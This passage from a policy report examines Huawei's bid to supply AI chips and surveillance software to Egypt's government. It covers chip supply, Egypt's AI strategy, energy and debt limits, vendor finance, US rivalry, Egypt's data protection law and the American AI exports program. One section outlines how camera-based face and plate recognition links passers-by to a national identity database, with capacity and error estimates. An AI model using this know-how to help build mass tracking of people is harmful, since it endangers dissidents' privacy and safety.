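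Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. For 2025, McGuire's aggressive case was 800,000 chips, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The US Commerce Department had expected only 200,000 from all of China. This is some reason to favour the higher unit numbers for 2026, although even those leave Huawei with a very small share.

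### Whether Egypt would get its chips

The 950DT is in use, at least in China. ServerNews reported that Huawei and a local branch of China Telecom opened a liquid-cooled cluster in Shanghai in September 2026, with room for 1,024 of the chips. Another cluster, which cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), began operating in Shantou in November. The Shantou cluster serves foreign customers from inside China, so Huawei can sell computing abroad without exporting the chips.

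If all 2,008 of Egypt's chips were 950DTs, they would be about 0.6% of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT output for 2026. Huawei can supply that many, but it would have to delay another customer's order. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up", and DeepSeek's planned purchase alone equals half of the year's estimated 950DT output. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. McGuire thought it very unlikely that China would spare scarce chips for data centres abroad. The Egyptian bid suggests that Huawei is willing to spare a few, perhaps because it values a first foreign customer more than another small Chinese one.

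A big follow-up order would be harder to supply. A 200 MW site, like the one planned with Nvidia technology, would need almost 100,000 950DTs, nearly a third of the estimated output for 2026. Production should grow, but so will Chinese demand.

Timing might matter more to Egypt than quantity. Huawei plans to release the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). If Egypt signed in December 2026 and Huawei kept to its 12-month schedule, the data centres would open with chips a generation old. Egypt could reasonably ask for the newer chips or a lower price.

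## Why does Egypt want AI data centres, and what limits its choice?

Egypt wants AI computing for public services, its own Arabic language model and a bigger technology industry, but has had very little so far. Huawei's bid is small enough that Egypt's gas shortage and debts wouldn't rule it out, though both matter for the much larger data centres Egypt plans. The harder limit is political, because Egypt relies on the United States and its partners for weapons and rescue loans, and on Chinese companies for telecoms equipment and construction finance, and wants to keep both relationships.

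### The government's plans

Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and published its first AI strategy in 2021, according to the International Science Council (2026). The second edition, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (National Council for Artificial Intelligence, 2025), covers 2025 to 2030. The council wants to double the number of AI specialists to 30,000 by 2030 and help establish more than 250 AI companies. It also wants a "national foundation model", an Arabic large language model that ministries and companies could adapt to particular tasks.

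Most of the proposed uses are civilian, such as predicting crop diseases, screening patients for cancer, helping judges with legal research and answering tourists' questions. Egyptian developers have already built a speech recogniser for Egyptian Arabic, with a stated accuracy of 94.1%, which courts have used to produce their minutes. The strategy mentions detecting security threats as an opportunity, but defence isn't among its priority sectors. It therefore explains why Egypt wants more computing much better than it explains the military and surveillance uses in Huawei's bid.

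The strategy aims for the whole information and communications technology sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP by 2030, as the OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) confirms. Press reports often attribute that target to AI alone, and Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* reported a goal of more than $42.7 billion from AI alone. The confusion probably started in the strategy itself, because its footnote for the 7.7% leads to a study of AI's economic impact by the consultancy PwC. Neither figure gives much guidance on how many chips to buy.

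Under its infrastructure plan, the council intended to survey Egypt's computing needs, forecast them over five years and design a national data centre, partly so that less Egyptian data would have to leave the country. It also planned to seek partnerships with hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft. For hardware, officials were to "negotiate with 2+ manufacturers" and then sign long-term contracts. So Egypt was already planning to make suppliers compete well before Huawei's bid became public. The survey would be the best guide to whether 2,008 chips is a sensible number, but the published accounts of the bid don't mention it.

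### What Egypt already had

In its review of past work, the strategy describes only one state AI computer, which has 68 GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. Huawei's bid would provide about thirty times as many chips, although the models differ and the strategy doesn't name the older ones. The council listed inadequate research infrastructure among Egypt's weaknesses and cited a 2024 global AI index that ranked Egypt 52nd, behind Saudi Arabia (14th) and the United Arab Emirates (20th).

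Private companies had started to build as well. Hassan Allam, an Egyptian construction group, had a licence for a $400 million data centre project, and Huawei had been renting out computing from its Cairo cloud region since 2024. But a commercial data centre may contain mostly ordinary servers, so the size of an investment doesn't show how much AI computing it will provide.

Egypt's best asset for the data centre business is its location. Many of the submarine cables between Asia and Europe come ashore on its Red Sea coast, cross the country and continue under the Mediterranean. A data centre near those cables can serve customers on three continents with short delays. That helps Egypt's plan to export computing, but it is almost irrelevant to the government tender, whose users are in Egypt.

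Egypt's supply of engineers is a less certain advantage. Universities are opening more computing faculties, and public research centres employ hundreds of AI researchers. But the council lists a shortage of highly qualified senior professionals as a weakness and the loss of researchers to foreign employers as a threat. Huawei's chips would probably make the shortage worse, because experience with Nvidia's software is more common and more useful for finding a job. A local data centre with either company's chips would still give some engineers and researchers a reason to stay in Egypt.

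### Electricity and gas

Egypt became a net exporter of liquefied natural gas in 2018, after the discovery of the huge offshore Zohr field, but by mid-2023 falling output and a hot summer had led to severe blackouts and a halt to exports. Imports made up 20.3% of Egypt's total energy supply in 2023, according to *Egypt as a Middle Power* (Haggag, 2026), a study for Harvard University's Belfer Center. Much of the imported gas comes from Israel, which shut down its Leviathan field several times during the war that began in October 2023.

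Suppose a data centre's electricity came entirely from imported gas at $12 per million British thermal units, burned in power stations that are 50% efficient. By a rough calculation, Huawei's proposed system, at about four megawatts, would use about $3 million of gas a year, and a 200-megawatt centre would use about $140 million. Seven centres of that size would use about $1 billion of gas a year, all paid for in foreign currency.

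Renewable power could replace some of the gas. Egypt had 9.1 gigawatts of renewable capacity at the end of 2025, the most in North Africa. Solar panels produce only about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a 200-megawatt centre would need roughly 800 megawatts of panels, plus storage or another source for the night. Energy therefore seriously limits Egypt's ambition to export computing, but is only a minor limit on the Huawei bid.

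### Debt, dollars and the IMF

Egypt's public debt had risen to over 90% of GDP by 2024, and Haggag reports that servicing it took 61% of general government revenue. Every new project has to compete for the rest. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) still considered debt the key weakness in November 2026, according to *IMF reaches deal with Egypt to unlock $2.3bn* (Tabikha, 2026).

A shortage of foreign currency made it hard for Egypt to pay for imports in 2023 and early 2024, but The New Arab reported in late 2025 that the shortage had eased. The IMF (2026) put Egypt's gross reserves at about $59.2 billion in December 2025, up from $54.9 billion a year earlier. It also reported a current account deficit of 4.2% of GDP, which means Egypt still has to attract a lot of money from abroad each year to cover its foreign spending.

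Egypt's finances can change quickly. Suez Canal receipts fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024, after attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement drove ships away from the Red Sea. By July 2026 receipts were recovering and helping the economy grow at 5%, according to *Egypt secures $1.8bn IMF funding as economy weathers Iran war fallout* (Rahman, 2026). Inflation was still 14.3% in June.

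Egypt's $8 billion IMF loan programme is also about to end. The IMF had paid out about $7.3 billion by the end of July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Completes Egypt Reviews, Unlocks $1.8 Billion* (2026). In November, IMF staff and Egypt agreed on final reviews that could release about $2.3 billion more, including money from a separate climate-related facility. EconoTimes' *IMF Egypt Deal Could Make $2.3 Billion Available After Board Vote* (2026) reported that the IMF's board still had to approve this and that both arrangements expire on 15 December. Diarra's *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026) reported that Egypt's prime minister expected the board to meet before mid-December.

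The IMF wants Egypt to manage its debt more actively and reduce the state's role in the economy. A private data centre that rents computing to ministries would fit this advice better than one the state buys and runs. But Egypt could afford the Huawei bid either way. At the price Epoch AI assumes, the chips would cost about $40 million, less than 0.1% of the country's reserves. Even if the complete system cost three times as much, Egypt could pay for it if the government made it a priority.

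### How a loan could beat a faster chip

Vendor finance is credit that a supplier offers or arranges so that a customer can buy its product. Chinese companies have used a similar arrangement in Egypt on a much larger scale. In 2017, China State Construction Engineering Corporation agreed to build the business district of the New Administrative Capital, the government's new city east of Cairo, for $3 billion. Haggag writes that Chinese state banks were to provide 85% of the funding by lending to the Egyptian agency responsible for the city.

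For a hypothetical $100 million data centre on similar terms, Egypt would pay $15 million at the start and borrow the other $85 million at 3% interest, repaid in ten equal yearly instalments. If Egypt would otherwise pay 9% to borrow dollars, the loan is worth about as much as a 21% discount on the data centre's price. These terms are invented because Huawei's are undisclosed.

On Epoch AI's figures, a discount of that size would still leave Nvidia's B300 with about 2.7 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar, down from 3.4 times. But it would put Huawei about a quarter ahead in memory bandwidth per dollar, where the two chips are otherwise about equal. For a ministry that mainly wants to run language models, the financing could therefore decide which chip it chooses.

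The loan would matter even more to a ministry with only $15 million to spend this year. It could use the loan to get the whole Huawei system now, or buy $15 million worth of American equipment, which would deliver only about half as much computing even at 3.4 times as much per dollar. A finance minister worried about total debt might still refuse the loan, but a ministry under pressure to open a data centre quickly would find it tempting.

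This advantage disappears if someone else pays for the American system. Gulf investors are the obvious candidates. In 2024 the Emirati state fund ADQ agreed to a $35 billion property deal on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, the largest investment project in the country's history. A few thousand Nvidia chips would cost far less. An American supplier could also arrange a loan.

### Huawei's position in Egypt

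Egypt had already chosen Huawei in 2024 to help build its national 5G mobile network, despite American warnings about espionage and data security. Haggag thinks Egypt valued Huawei's cost and quality, but also its offers of technology transfer, local production and help in building research skills. Huawei's cloud region in Cairo already sells database and AI services, and iAfrica reported that the company was forming partnerships with financial technology firms across the country.

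Egypt's AI strategy may also show Huawei's influence. One diagram labels the planned national model "L0" and the models for particular industries "L1", the labels Huawei uses for its Pangu family of AI models. This is only a hint, because consultants could have borrowed the terms.

None of this ties Egypt to Ascend chips technically. Phone networks and data centres exchange data through common standards, so a Huawei 5G network can carry traffic to a data centre that uses Nvidia chips. Huawei's advantages are that officials know the company, its engineers are already in the country and some agencies may have software that runs on its cloud. Moving a database to another cloud can take months, but agencies wouldn't have to do that if the government bought its AI chips elsewhere.

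Switching to Nvidia would be expensive once Egypt had bought the Ascend chips. Egypt could still use the building, the power connection and much of the cooling, but the chips and their special network would not fit into an Nvidia cluster, and engineers would have to convert software from Ascend to Nvidia. If Egypt switched after a year, it could lose most of what it had paid for the chips. After five years, it would probably be replacing the chips anyway, so the main cost would be retraining staff and adapting software. The length of the maintenance contract therefore matters a lot, and the strategy's preference for long-term contracts could work against Egypt.

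### Weapons and rescue money

Egypt's ties to the United States are older and deeper. Its American aid programme is the second largest, after Israel's, and much of the aid is for the military. In return, American forces get preferential passage through the Suez Canal and can use Egyptian airspace.

Egypt's relationship with the United States has been uneasy since 2013, when the Egyptian military removed President Mohamed Morsi and the Obama administration suspended deliveries of some major weapons. Haggag sees the suspension as a turning point, after which Egyptian leaders tried to protect themselves against another interruption. American arms made up 23% of Egypt's weapons imports between 2013 and 2023, down from 75% in the previous decade. Egypt bought more from France, Germany and Russia, and became Africa's largest buyer of Chinese military equipment.

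Two episodes suggest how Egypt might respond to pressure over Huawei. It ignored American advice on 5G, but it cancelled an order for Russian Su-35 fighter jets after Washington threatened sanctions under a 2017 law. Egypt seems to have given way on the jets because the threat was specific and the penalty would have been serious. An AI data centre for the armed forces falls between the two cases, because it is less conspicuous than a fighter jet but closer to military secrets than a phone network. A general expression of American concern would probably not stop a purchase.

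Egypt's finances also give Washington influence. When Egypt came close to economic collapse in 2024, the IMF, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates were the main contributors to a rescue package of about $70 billion. The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder. Chinese banks have financed towers in Egypt, but they haven't taken over the role of rescuing its economy. Obstructing a future IMF loan over 2,008 chips would be a big step for Washington, but Egyptian officials can't rule it out.

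### Keeping several partners

Haggag calls Egypt's approach "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". The government deals separately with Washington, Beijing, Moscow, Europe and the Gulf, and seeks benefits from each without taking sides. In 2024 it joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, while negotiating its rescue with the IMF. Haggag thinks this approach has worked well in the short term because it has brought in money from many sources. He is less confident about the long term, since Egypt has spent much of that money on giant construction projects and has not built a strong export industry.

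In a study published in June 2026, two months before the Huawei bid became public, he warned that the United States might draw "red lines" around its partners' dealings with China and force Egypt to choose. He advised against such red lines, partly because they could push Cairo closer to Beijing. His warning seems right in general, but Egypt gave up the Su-35 without changing sides, so it can probably tolerate a few specific prohibitions as long as they don't add up to a demand that it break with China.

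Haggag also describes a government in which the president makes the major decisions and ministries mostly carry them out. If that holds for this tender, diplomacy could outweigh the engineers' scores. Diplomacy also gives Egypt a reason to take its time, because Xi Jinping and the State Department both have reason to offer Cairo something while the tender is open, and would lose some of that interest once it chose a winner.

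### Chinese, American or both

A Chinese system makes most sense if Egypt wants a modest amount of computing power soon, without giving Washington a say in how it is used. Ascend chips could handle the work, Huawei already has staff in Cairo, and Chinese banks might lend the money. Egyptian generals have also had good reason since 2013 to dislike depending on American permission. But Egypt would then depend on a company that can't make enough chips for its customers at home. It might also be the first foreign government to use the chips, with no other government's experience of Huawei's support to judge by.

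The case for American chips is stronger for anything Egypt wants to expand. They do more computing per dollar and per megawatt, most AI researchers already know the software, and Nvidia can supply far more chips than Huawei. Foreign customers for Egypt's exported computing would probably prefer them. But American chips need an export licence, which might come with conditions that Egypt's armed forces or police would not accept.

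Buying from both sides would match Egypt's habits. It hired Nokia as well as Huawei for 5G, and the strategy calls for at least two hardware manufacturers. Splitting an order of 2,008 chips would be wasteful, because each half would need its own software, spare parts and specialists. It would be more practical to divide the national programme, so that Huawei could supply a small state system while private companies built larger centres with Nvidia chips, as some now plan to do.

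The two would probably need separate owners and networks. American officials might ask an Egyptian operator that wanted Nvidia chips to cut its ties with Huawei, as G42 did in the Emirates. If they applied that condition to the whole Egyptian government instead of one company, Egypt could no longer choose the mixed option.

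## What would the systems do, and who could control them?

The software in Huawei's bid would let Egyptian officials identify people and vehicles on camera and watch a whole city from one screen. Egypt's data protection law would do little to restrain the police or the armed forces, because it exempts the data they hold. A foreign government's influence over the system would depend mainly on who ran the data centres and could log in to them, and less on who made the chips.

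### From a street camera to a name

According to The Next Web, Huawei and iFlytek offered to recognise vehicles and people by checking them against a national population database. They also offered "situation awareness" (combining many sources of information into a live picture of events) and a "one screen panoramic view of the city". The published accounts name the military as a user but describe no military function.

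They don't explain the design either, but systems of this kind usually work like this:

1. Cameras send video to the data centre, where an inference chip runs a model that finds the faces and number plates in each frame.
2. For a vehicle, another model reads the plate, and ordinary software looks up the owner in the vehicle register.
3. For a person, a model converts the face into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train this model so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists.
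4. The system compares the new list with lists it made earlier from identity-card photos. If the closest match is similar enough, it attaches that person's name and identity number.
5. The system stores the identity, time and place, and shows alerts and live video on a map.

The stored records matter as much as the live map. With enough cameras, an official could look up where someone went last month and who was nearby, even if nobody was interested in that person at the time.

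Matching faces needs little computing power. If the database held 70 million photos, each with an embedding of 512 16-bit numbers, the embeddings would take up about 72 GB, which fits in the memory of one Ascend 950DT. At its theoretical peak, that chip could check almost 7,000 faces a second against every photo.

Analysing the video takes much more computing power. If the system examined five frames a second from each camera, at 100 billion operations a frame, a 950DT running at 30% of its peak could handle about 290 cameras. The 600 inference chips together could handle roughly 175,000, although decoding the video might lower that number. On these assumptions, the bid includes enough chips to monitor a very large city and still do other government work.

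Accuracy is harder to achieve. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 70 million photos would return about 70 wrong people. Checking passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 names would be more practical, but scanning a million faces a day would still produce about 10,000 false alerts daily. Officials could require closer matches, but the software would then miss more of the people they were looking for. The one-in-a-million error rate is only an illustration, since no accuracy figures for the Egyptian proposal are public.

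### Why the United States listed iFlytek

The US Commerce Department added iFlytek to the Entity List in October 2019, along with seven other companies and 20 police bodies in China's Xinjiang region. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked all 28 to human rights abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, including "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance". It gave one reason for the whole group and didn't describe what iFlytek had done.

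Human Rights Watch's *China Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017) reported that iFlytek was helping the authorities elsewhere in China develop a pilot police system to pick out targeted voices in phone calls automatically. The accounts of the Egyptian bid mention no phone monitoring, but iFlytek could probably offer something similar, given its earlier Arabic speech research with Egypt's communications ministry.

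iFlytek said that it expected no significant impact from the listing and would appeal to the US government, according to Yicai Global's *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban*. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told employees that "no power can stop us", as CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* recounts. Neither statement, as reported, answers the allegation about Xinjiang. Beijing did answer it. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said there were "no human rights issues in Xinjiang" and described China's policies there as legitimate counterterrorism.

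### Surveillance in Egypt and earlier Huawei projects

Egypt's government already has a record of digital surveillance. In 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to install Predator spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence.

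Egypt already has city-wide cameras from both Chinese and American suppliers. In 2019 the American company Honeywell announced a surveillance system for the New Administrative Capital with more than 6,000 cameras and software to monitor crowds and flag suspicious people.

There is less evidence that China has influenced Egyptian practice. The Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* cites a report by Freedom House, an American democracy group, that Beijing hosted media officials from Egypt and other Arab states for sessions on censorship and surveillance. This does not show what the officials did afterwards. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, argued that the Huawei deal would make it easier for Egypt to watch dissidents. That is a prediction, but the spyware case makes it a reasonable one.

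One worry raised by Huawei's earlier government projects in Africa is that a government will use the supplier's staff against its opponents. TheCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted messages and track political opponents. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved, and Huawei denied the allegations.

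The other worry is that a foreign state will take the customer's data. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Huawei had helped equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. All the parties denied it, and nobody has publicly confirmed how the transfers worked or who was responsible. The case is weak evidence that Huawei spied on a customer, but it is a good reason to inspect a system's network traffic.

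These systems may also do less for public safety than advertised. Huawei credited its cameras in Kenya with a 46% fall in crime in the areas they covered. In 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared that claim with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Crime has many causes, so these figures can't isolate the cameras' effect, but they give Egypt little reason to expect a large improvement.

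### Egypt's data protection law

Egypt passed its Personal Data Protection Law in 2020, but the government did not issue the detailed regulations until 1 November 2025. Organisations then had one year to comply. *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), by the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, gives the deadline as 1 November 2026, while Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026) says full enforcement starts on 31 October.

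The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Center, is new. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt's data watchdog to be fully operational by November 2026* reported that organisations would start applying for licences in November and that the centre did not plan to begin full-scale inspections immediately.

Even the licensing timetable is unclear. Masaar points out that the law gives the centre 90 days to decide on an application, while the regulations give it 90 working days. For a company that applied on 1 November, the deadline would be the end of January under the law but early March under the regulations. If the centre doesn't reply in time, the application counts as rejected.

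The law's exemptions matter far more to the Huawei bid than its timetable. Article 3 of the opening provisions excludes "personal data held by national security authorities", according to Andersen's unofficial English translation, *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026). The law defines those authorities as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency.

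The interior ministry runs both the police and the civil registry that issues identity cards. The law might therefore not cover the camera records or the population database, whoever supplied the chips.

Article 3 exempts data held by national security bodies, as well as data they choose to exclude "for other considerations". An intelligence agency might be able to exempt records held by a transport ministry, for example. TheCUBE Research describes the article as putting these bodies "outside the law entirely", which is slightly inaccurate. The article exempts data and not the bodies themselves, but it may also cover data held by others. Masaar and the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights (2026), in *اللائحة التنفيذية لقانون حماية البيانات الشخصية*, criticised the exemption as broad and loosely worded, and warned that people's rights would depend on who held their data.

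The law could still apply if civilian agencies used the data centres. LEX Africa's *Data Protection and Privacy Regulation in Egypt effective from 1 November 2026* (2026) says the law covers certain public bodies in their "non-sovereign activities". A public hospital that used face recognition at its entrance might then need a licence, because the law treats biometric data as sensitive. It would also need patients' written consent unless another law allowed the processing. The regulations require anyone who trains AI on personal data to follow recognised principles and avoid harming the people concerned, but this requirement is too vague to settle many cases.

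The rules on sending data abroad could also affect maintenance. The law's definition of a cross-border transfer includes displaying or retrieving personal data from outside Egypt. If an engineer in Shenzhen or Seattle opened a patient's record while fixing a fault, that would probably count as a transfer and need the centre's permission. Opening a police record would not need that permission, though the contract or another law might forbid it.

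### Control from abroad

The table lists who could legally demand data separately from who could access it in practice, because a foreign government may be legally entitled to demand data it cannot reach, and an engineer may have access without any legal right to take the data. It also includes what is publicly known about actual use.

| Means of control | Legal power | Technical ability | Known use |
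|---|---|---|---|
| Remote maintenance and updates | Depends on the contract, which is not public | Extensive if the supplier keeps administrator accounts, slight if Egyptians run an isolated system | Huawei staff reportedly helped Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Chinese organisations must assist state intelligence work | Only as much access as Huawei or iFlytek has | No confirmed case at a Huawei data centre abroad |
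| US CLOUD Act | US authorities can order providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even abroad | Only as much access as the provider has | American investigators use such orders in criminal cases; none is known for an Egyptian state AI system |
| US export licences | Washington can set conditions and withdraw permission | Can stop deliveries and support, but gives no access to data | Conditions on chips for the Gulf |
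| Location checks on US chips | Some members of Congress want to require them | Can show roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing | Nvidia has built optional software |

Maintenance is the most direct route to the data, because a supplier's engineers may want to log in when something breaks. Encryption protects stored files, but the chips normally have to work on decrypted data, so a person with full control of a server can often read what it is processing. An update could also contain hidden code. Egypt could reduce these risks by cutting the system off from the internet, checking updates before installing them and letting foreign engineers in only under supervision, but repairs would then take longer.

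It is unclear who would run the Huawei system. TheCUBE Research calls it a "vendor-operated model", meaning Huawei and iFlytek would operate it, but neither The Next Web nor Alhurra reports this. TheCUBE Research advises Egypt to insist on its own operators, its own encryption keys and a log of every visit by the supplier. The article's author sells assessments of this kind, but the advice is sensible for both Chinese and American equipment.

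China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has argued that Chinese law can't force it to install back doors in its products. The intelligence law also requires organisations to keep intelligence work secret, so outsiders can't easily test Huawei's claim, and the absence of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance.

The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, is narrower and easier to challenge. American investigators generally need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, which the company can contest in court. The act could apply if Microsoft ran the data centre and held Egyptian data, but if an Egyptian company bought Nvidia chips and ran them itself, Nvidia would have no data to hand over. TheCUBE Research therefore goes too far in treating the act as part of any American offer.

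Export licences give Washington a different kind of influence, over future supplies. Refusing to license spare parts or an expansion would not turn off the chips Egypt already had, but it would gradually make the system harder to maintain. A Huawei system would not entirely avoid this problem. Mohamed Azzam, the technology management specialist, told Alhurra that tighter American restrictions could disrupt Huawei's deliveries of chips and software updates even after the centre had opened.

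Location checks would help catch smuggling. In one design, a server sends a random message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Such checks could reveal that a chip bound for Cairo had ended up in China. Some officials might worry that the same hardware could later let Washington disable chips remotely, but Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch.

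Egypt would therefore probably have more ways to contest a demand for its data if a company such as Microsoft ran an American system than if Huawei ran a Chinese one. The difference would be much smaller if Egyptians ran an isolated system themselves. But neither arrangement would protect Egyptians from their own government. For example, giving the interior ministry complete control of a system could greatly strengthen Egypt's sovereignty but severely harm dissidents' privacy.

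### Would an American offer limit surveillance?

There are no reported limits on surveillance or military use in an American offer. TheCUBE Research states that "neither bidder imposes usage restrictions", but Bloomberg's account is less definite. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, it was unclear which applications any American bid would focus on and whether Washington would restrict particular uses.

The United States could use the export licence to restrict what the chips are used for, for example by forbidding mass face recognition. It would then need a way to check compliance, such as inspections or an American operator, and Egypt's security services might refuse both. Replacing Huawei would remove iFlytek from the project, but without such restrictions Egypt could buy recognition software elsewhere and run it on Nvidia chips.

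## How did the US government respond?

The State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer to Egypt, but there is no good evidence that anyone submitted one. The main US programme for selling AI abroad was little help in August, because the Commerce Department did not announce the first approved packages until November. The US government can speed up an export licence and help with loans, but it can't make a company bid or make Egypt accept.

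### The approach to three companies

It is not clear how American officials found out about Huawei's offer. The Next Web reported only that the State Department contacted the three companies when the Trump administration learned of it, and gave no date for either event. Someone in Cairo may have told the Americans. Egypt already planned to make hardware suppliers compete, and an official who wanted better terms from Huawei would have had a good reason to do so.

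Washington seems to have been poorly prepared. The Next Web reported that American infrastructure companies had not traditionally treated Egypt as a market, and Alhurra noted that US technology diplomacy had focused on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The State Department spokesperson who called Egypt "one of dozens of countries" in talks also said that the United States "stands ready to partner with countries on AI development and deployment". The spokesperson promised to respect those countries' sovereignty, but mentioned no company, price or number of chips, so we can't tell from the statement whether anyone was preparing a bid. We also can't infer much from Microsoft's refusal to comment or the silence of Nvidia and AMD, since companies often keep quiet about a bid before they win it.

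There is fairly good evidence that US officials contacted companies, but when Channel Insider reported on it in August, no company had confirmed joining a consortium, a group that shares the work of one offer. Even if companies form a consortium, they could still decide not to bid.

Lee's reference to a rival offer is weak evidence of a bid, because Lee named no bidder and was probably summarising the Bloomberg report loosely. In Al-Eqtisadiah's version of that report, American officials were still preparing an offer.

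An American consortium met Egypt's communications minister in September, which may have added to the confusion. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* describes talks about a large data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's submarine cables. Heka Data's chairman, Ahmed El-Hefny, led the delegation. The project sounds like a commercial development for customers in several countries rather than an answer to Huawei in the government tender.

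### The American AI Exports Program

When Bloomberg asked about Egypt, the State Department pointed to the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320 (International Trade Administration, 2025). The order directs the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications.

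The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a package to have five layers. Huawei's bid recognisably matches at least three of them.

| Layer | What it includes | Closest match in the Huawei bid |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services | 2,008 Ascend chips |
| Data | Systems that deliver data and label it for training | Not reported |
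| Models | AI models and systems | iFlytek's recognition models |
| Security | Protection for the models and systems | Not reported |
| Applications | Software for a particular use, such as healthcare, defence or government administration | City-wide monitoring |

A consortium can have any number of members, but one American company, the "anchor member", has to lead it. The anchor must have experience abroad and can't be a subsidiary of a foreign company. It submits a proposal explaining who would build, own and operate the system, which countries the package is for and what federal support would help. It doesn't need to have a customer yet.

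The Commerce Department plans to check within 14 business days that a proposal is complete, and then to decide within 60 days. It consults the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

Several of the rules would affect a package for Egypt:

- At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. This could be awkward for packages with Nvidia chips, since Taiwan's TSMC makes the dies, but Commerce can allow exceptions.
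- No company based in China or under Chinese control can take part, even as a subcontractor. Huawei's engineers in Cairo could not help to install or maintain the system.
- A package can't include Chinese open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run.
- In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the AI model for its own country. An Egyptian developer might therefore be able to contribute the Arabic model that Egypt wants.

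In April 2026, the Commerce Department also wrote that a proposal would generally have a stronger case if American support could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country such as China. Egypt's tender fits that description closely.

### What the programme had produced

The programme's rollout had already "been delayed and sometimes marred by confusion" when the Commerce Department announced in March 2026 that applications would open, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) confirms that they submitted 78 applications. That was three times as many as the government had expected, and officials worried that they had too few staff for the wider work of promoting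 American business abroad, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

In late August, The Next Web reported that the programme had produced no deals more than a year after its launch. That is accurate, but applications had been open to companies for less than five months. The more important problem for Egypt was that the State Department had no approved packages to show it.

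Under its own timetable, the Commerce Department should have decided on all complete applications by late September. It announced the first 33 consortia about two months later, on 16 November, having renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence").

Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 anchor companies, including IBM and Microsoft, behind the 33 consortia. US officials can therefore offer foreign governments at least one package led by a company that the State Department had approached about Egypt. But the article doesn't name the countries the packages are for, and it notes that selection brings access to government support, not an export contract. The programme had no known output in August, and by November it had produced a list of approved sellers but no known sales.

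Not all of the 33 packages are alternatives to Huawei's bid. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one that uses Salesforce's own cloud system, with AI agents running on models from Salesforce and other companies. A ministry might buy that to handle paperwork, but it would be an odd replacement for a government data centre with its own training chips.

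A newer route looks much more suitable. From 30 November, companies could apply as an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal, offering only the layers the customer needs. For example, Nvidia could supply chips for Egypt without finding partners for all five layers. But this route opened three months after Bloomberg reported the Huawei bid. If applications take as long as they do under the April rules, a consortium that applied on the first day might wait until mid-February 2027 for a decision.

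The slow start doesn't fully explain the lack of a known American bid, because companies don't need the programme's approval to bid abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the programme adds to its existing help for exporters, and the department can still support companies that are not on the list.

### Public money for an American offer

A consortium can request federal support such as loans, loan guarantees, investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which can compensate a company if, for example, a foreign government seizes its property. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* reports that some of this support would go through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of government agencies.

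The Commerce Department's call for proposals doesn't name the lenders, but three agencies normally provide these kinds of support. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from private banks. The US International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad and insures them. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies.

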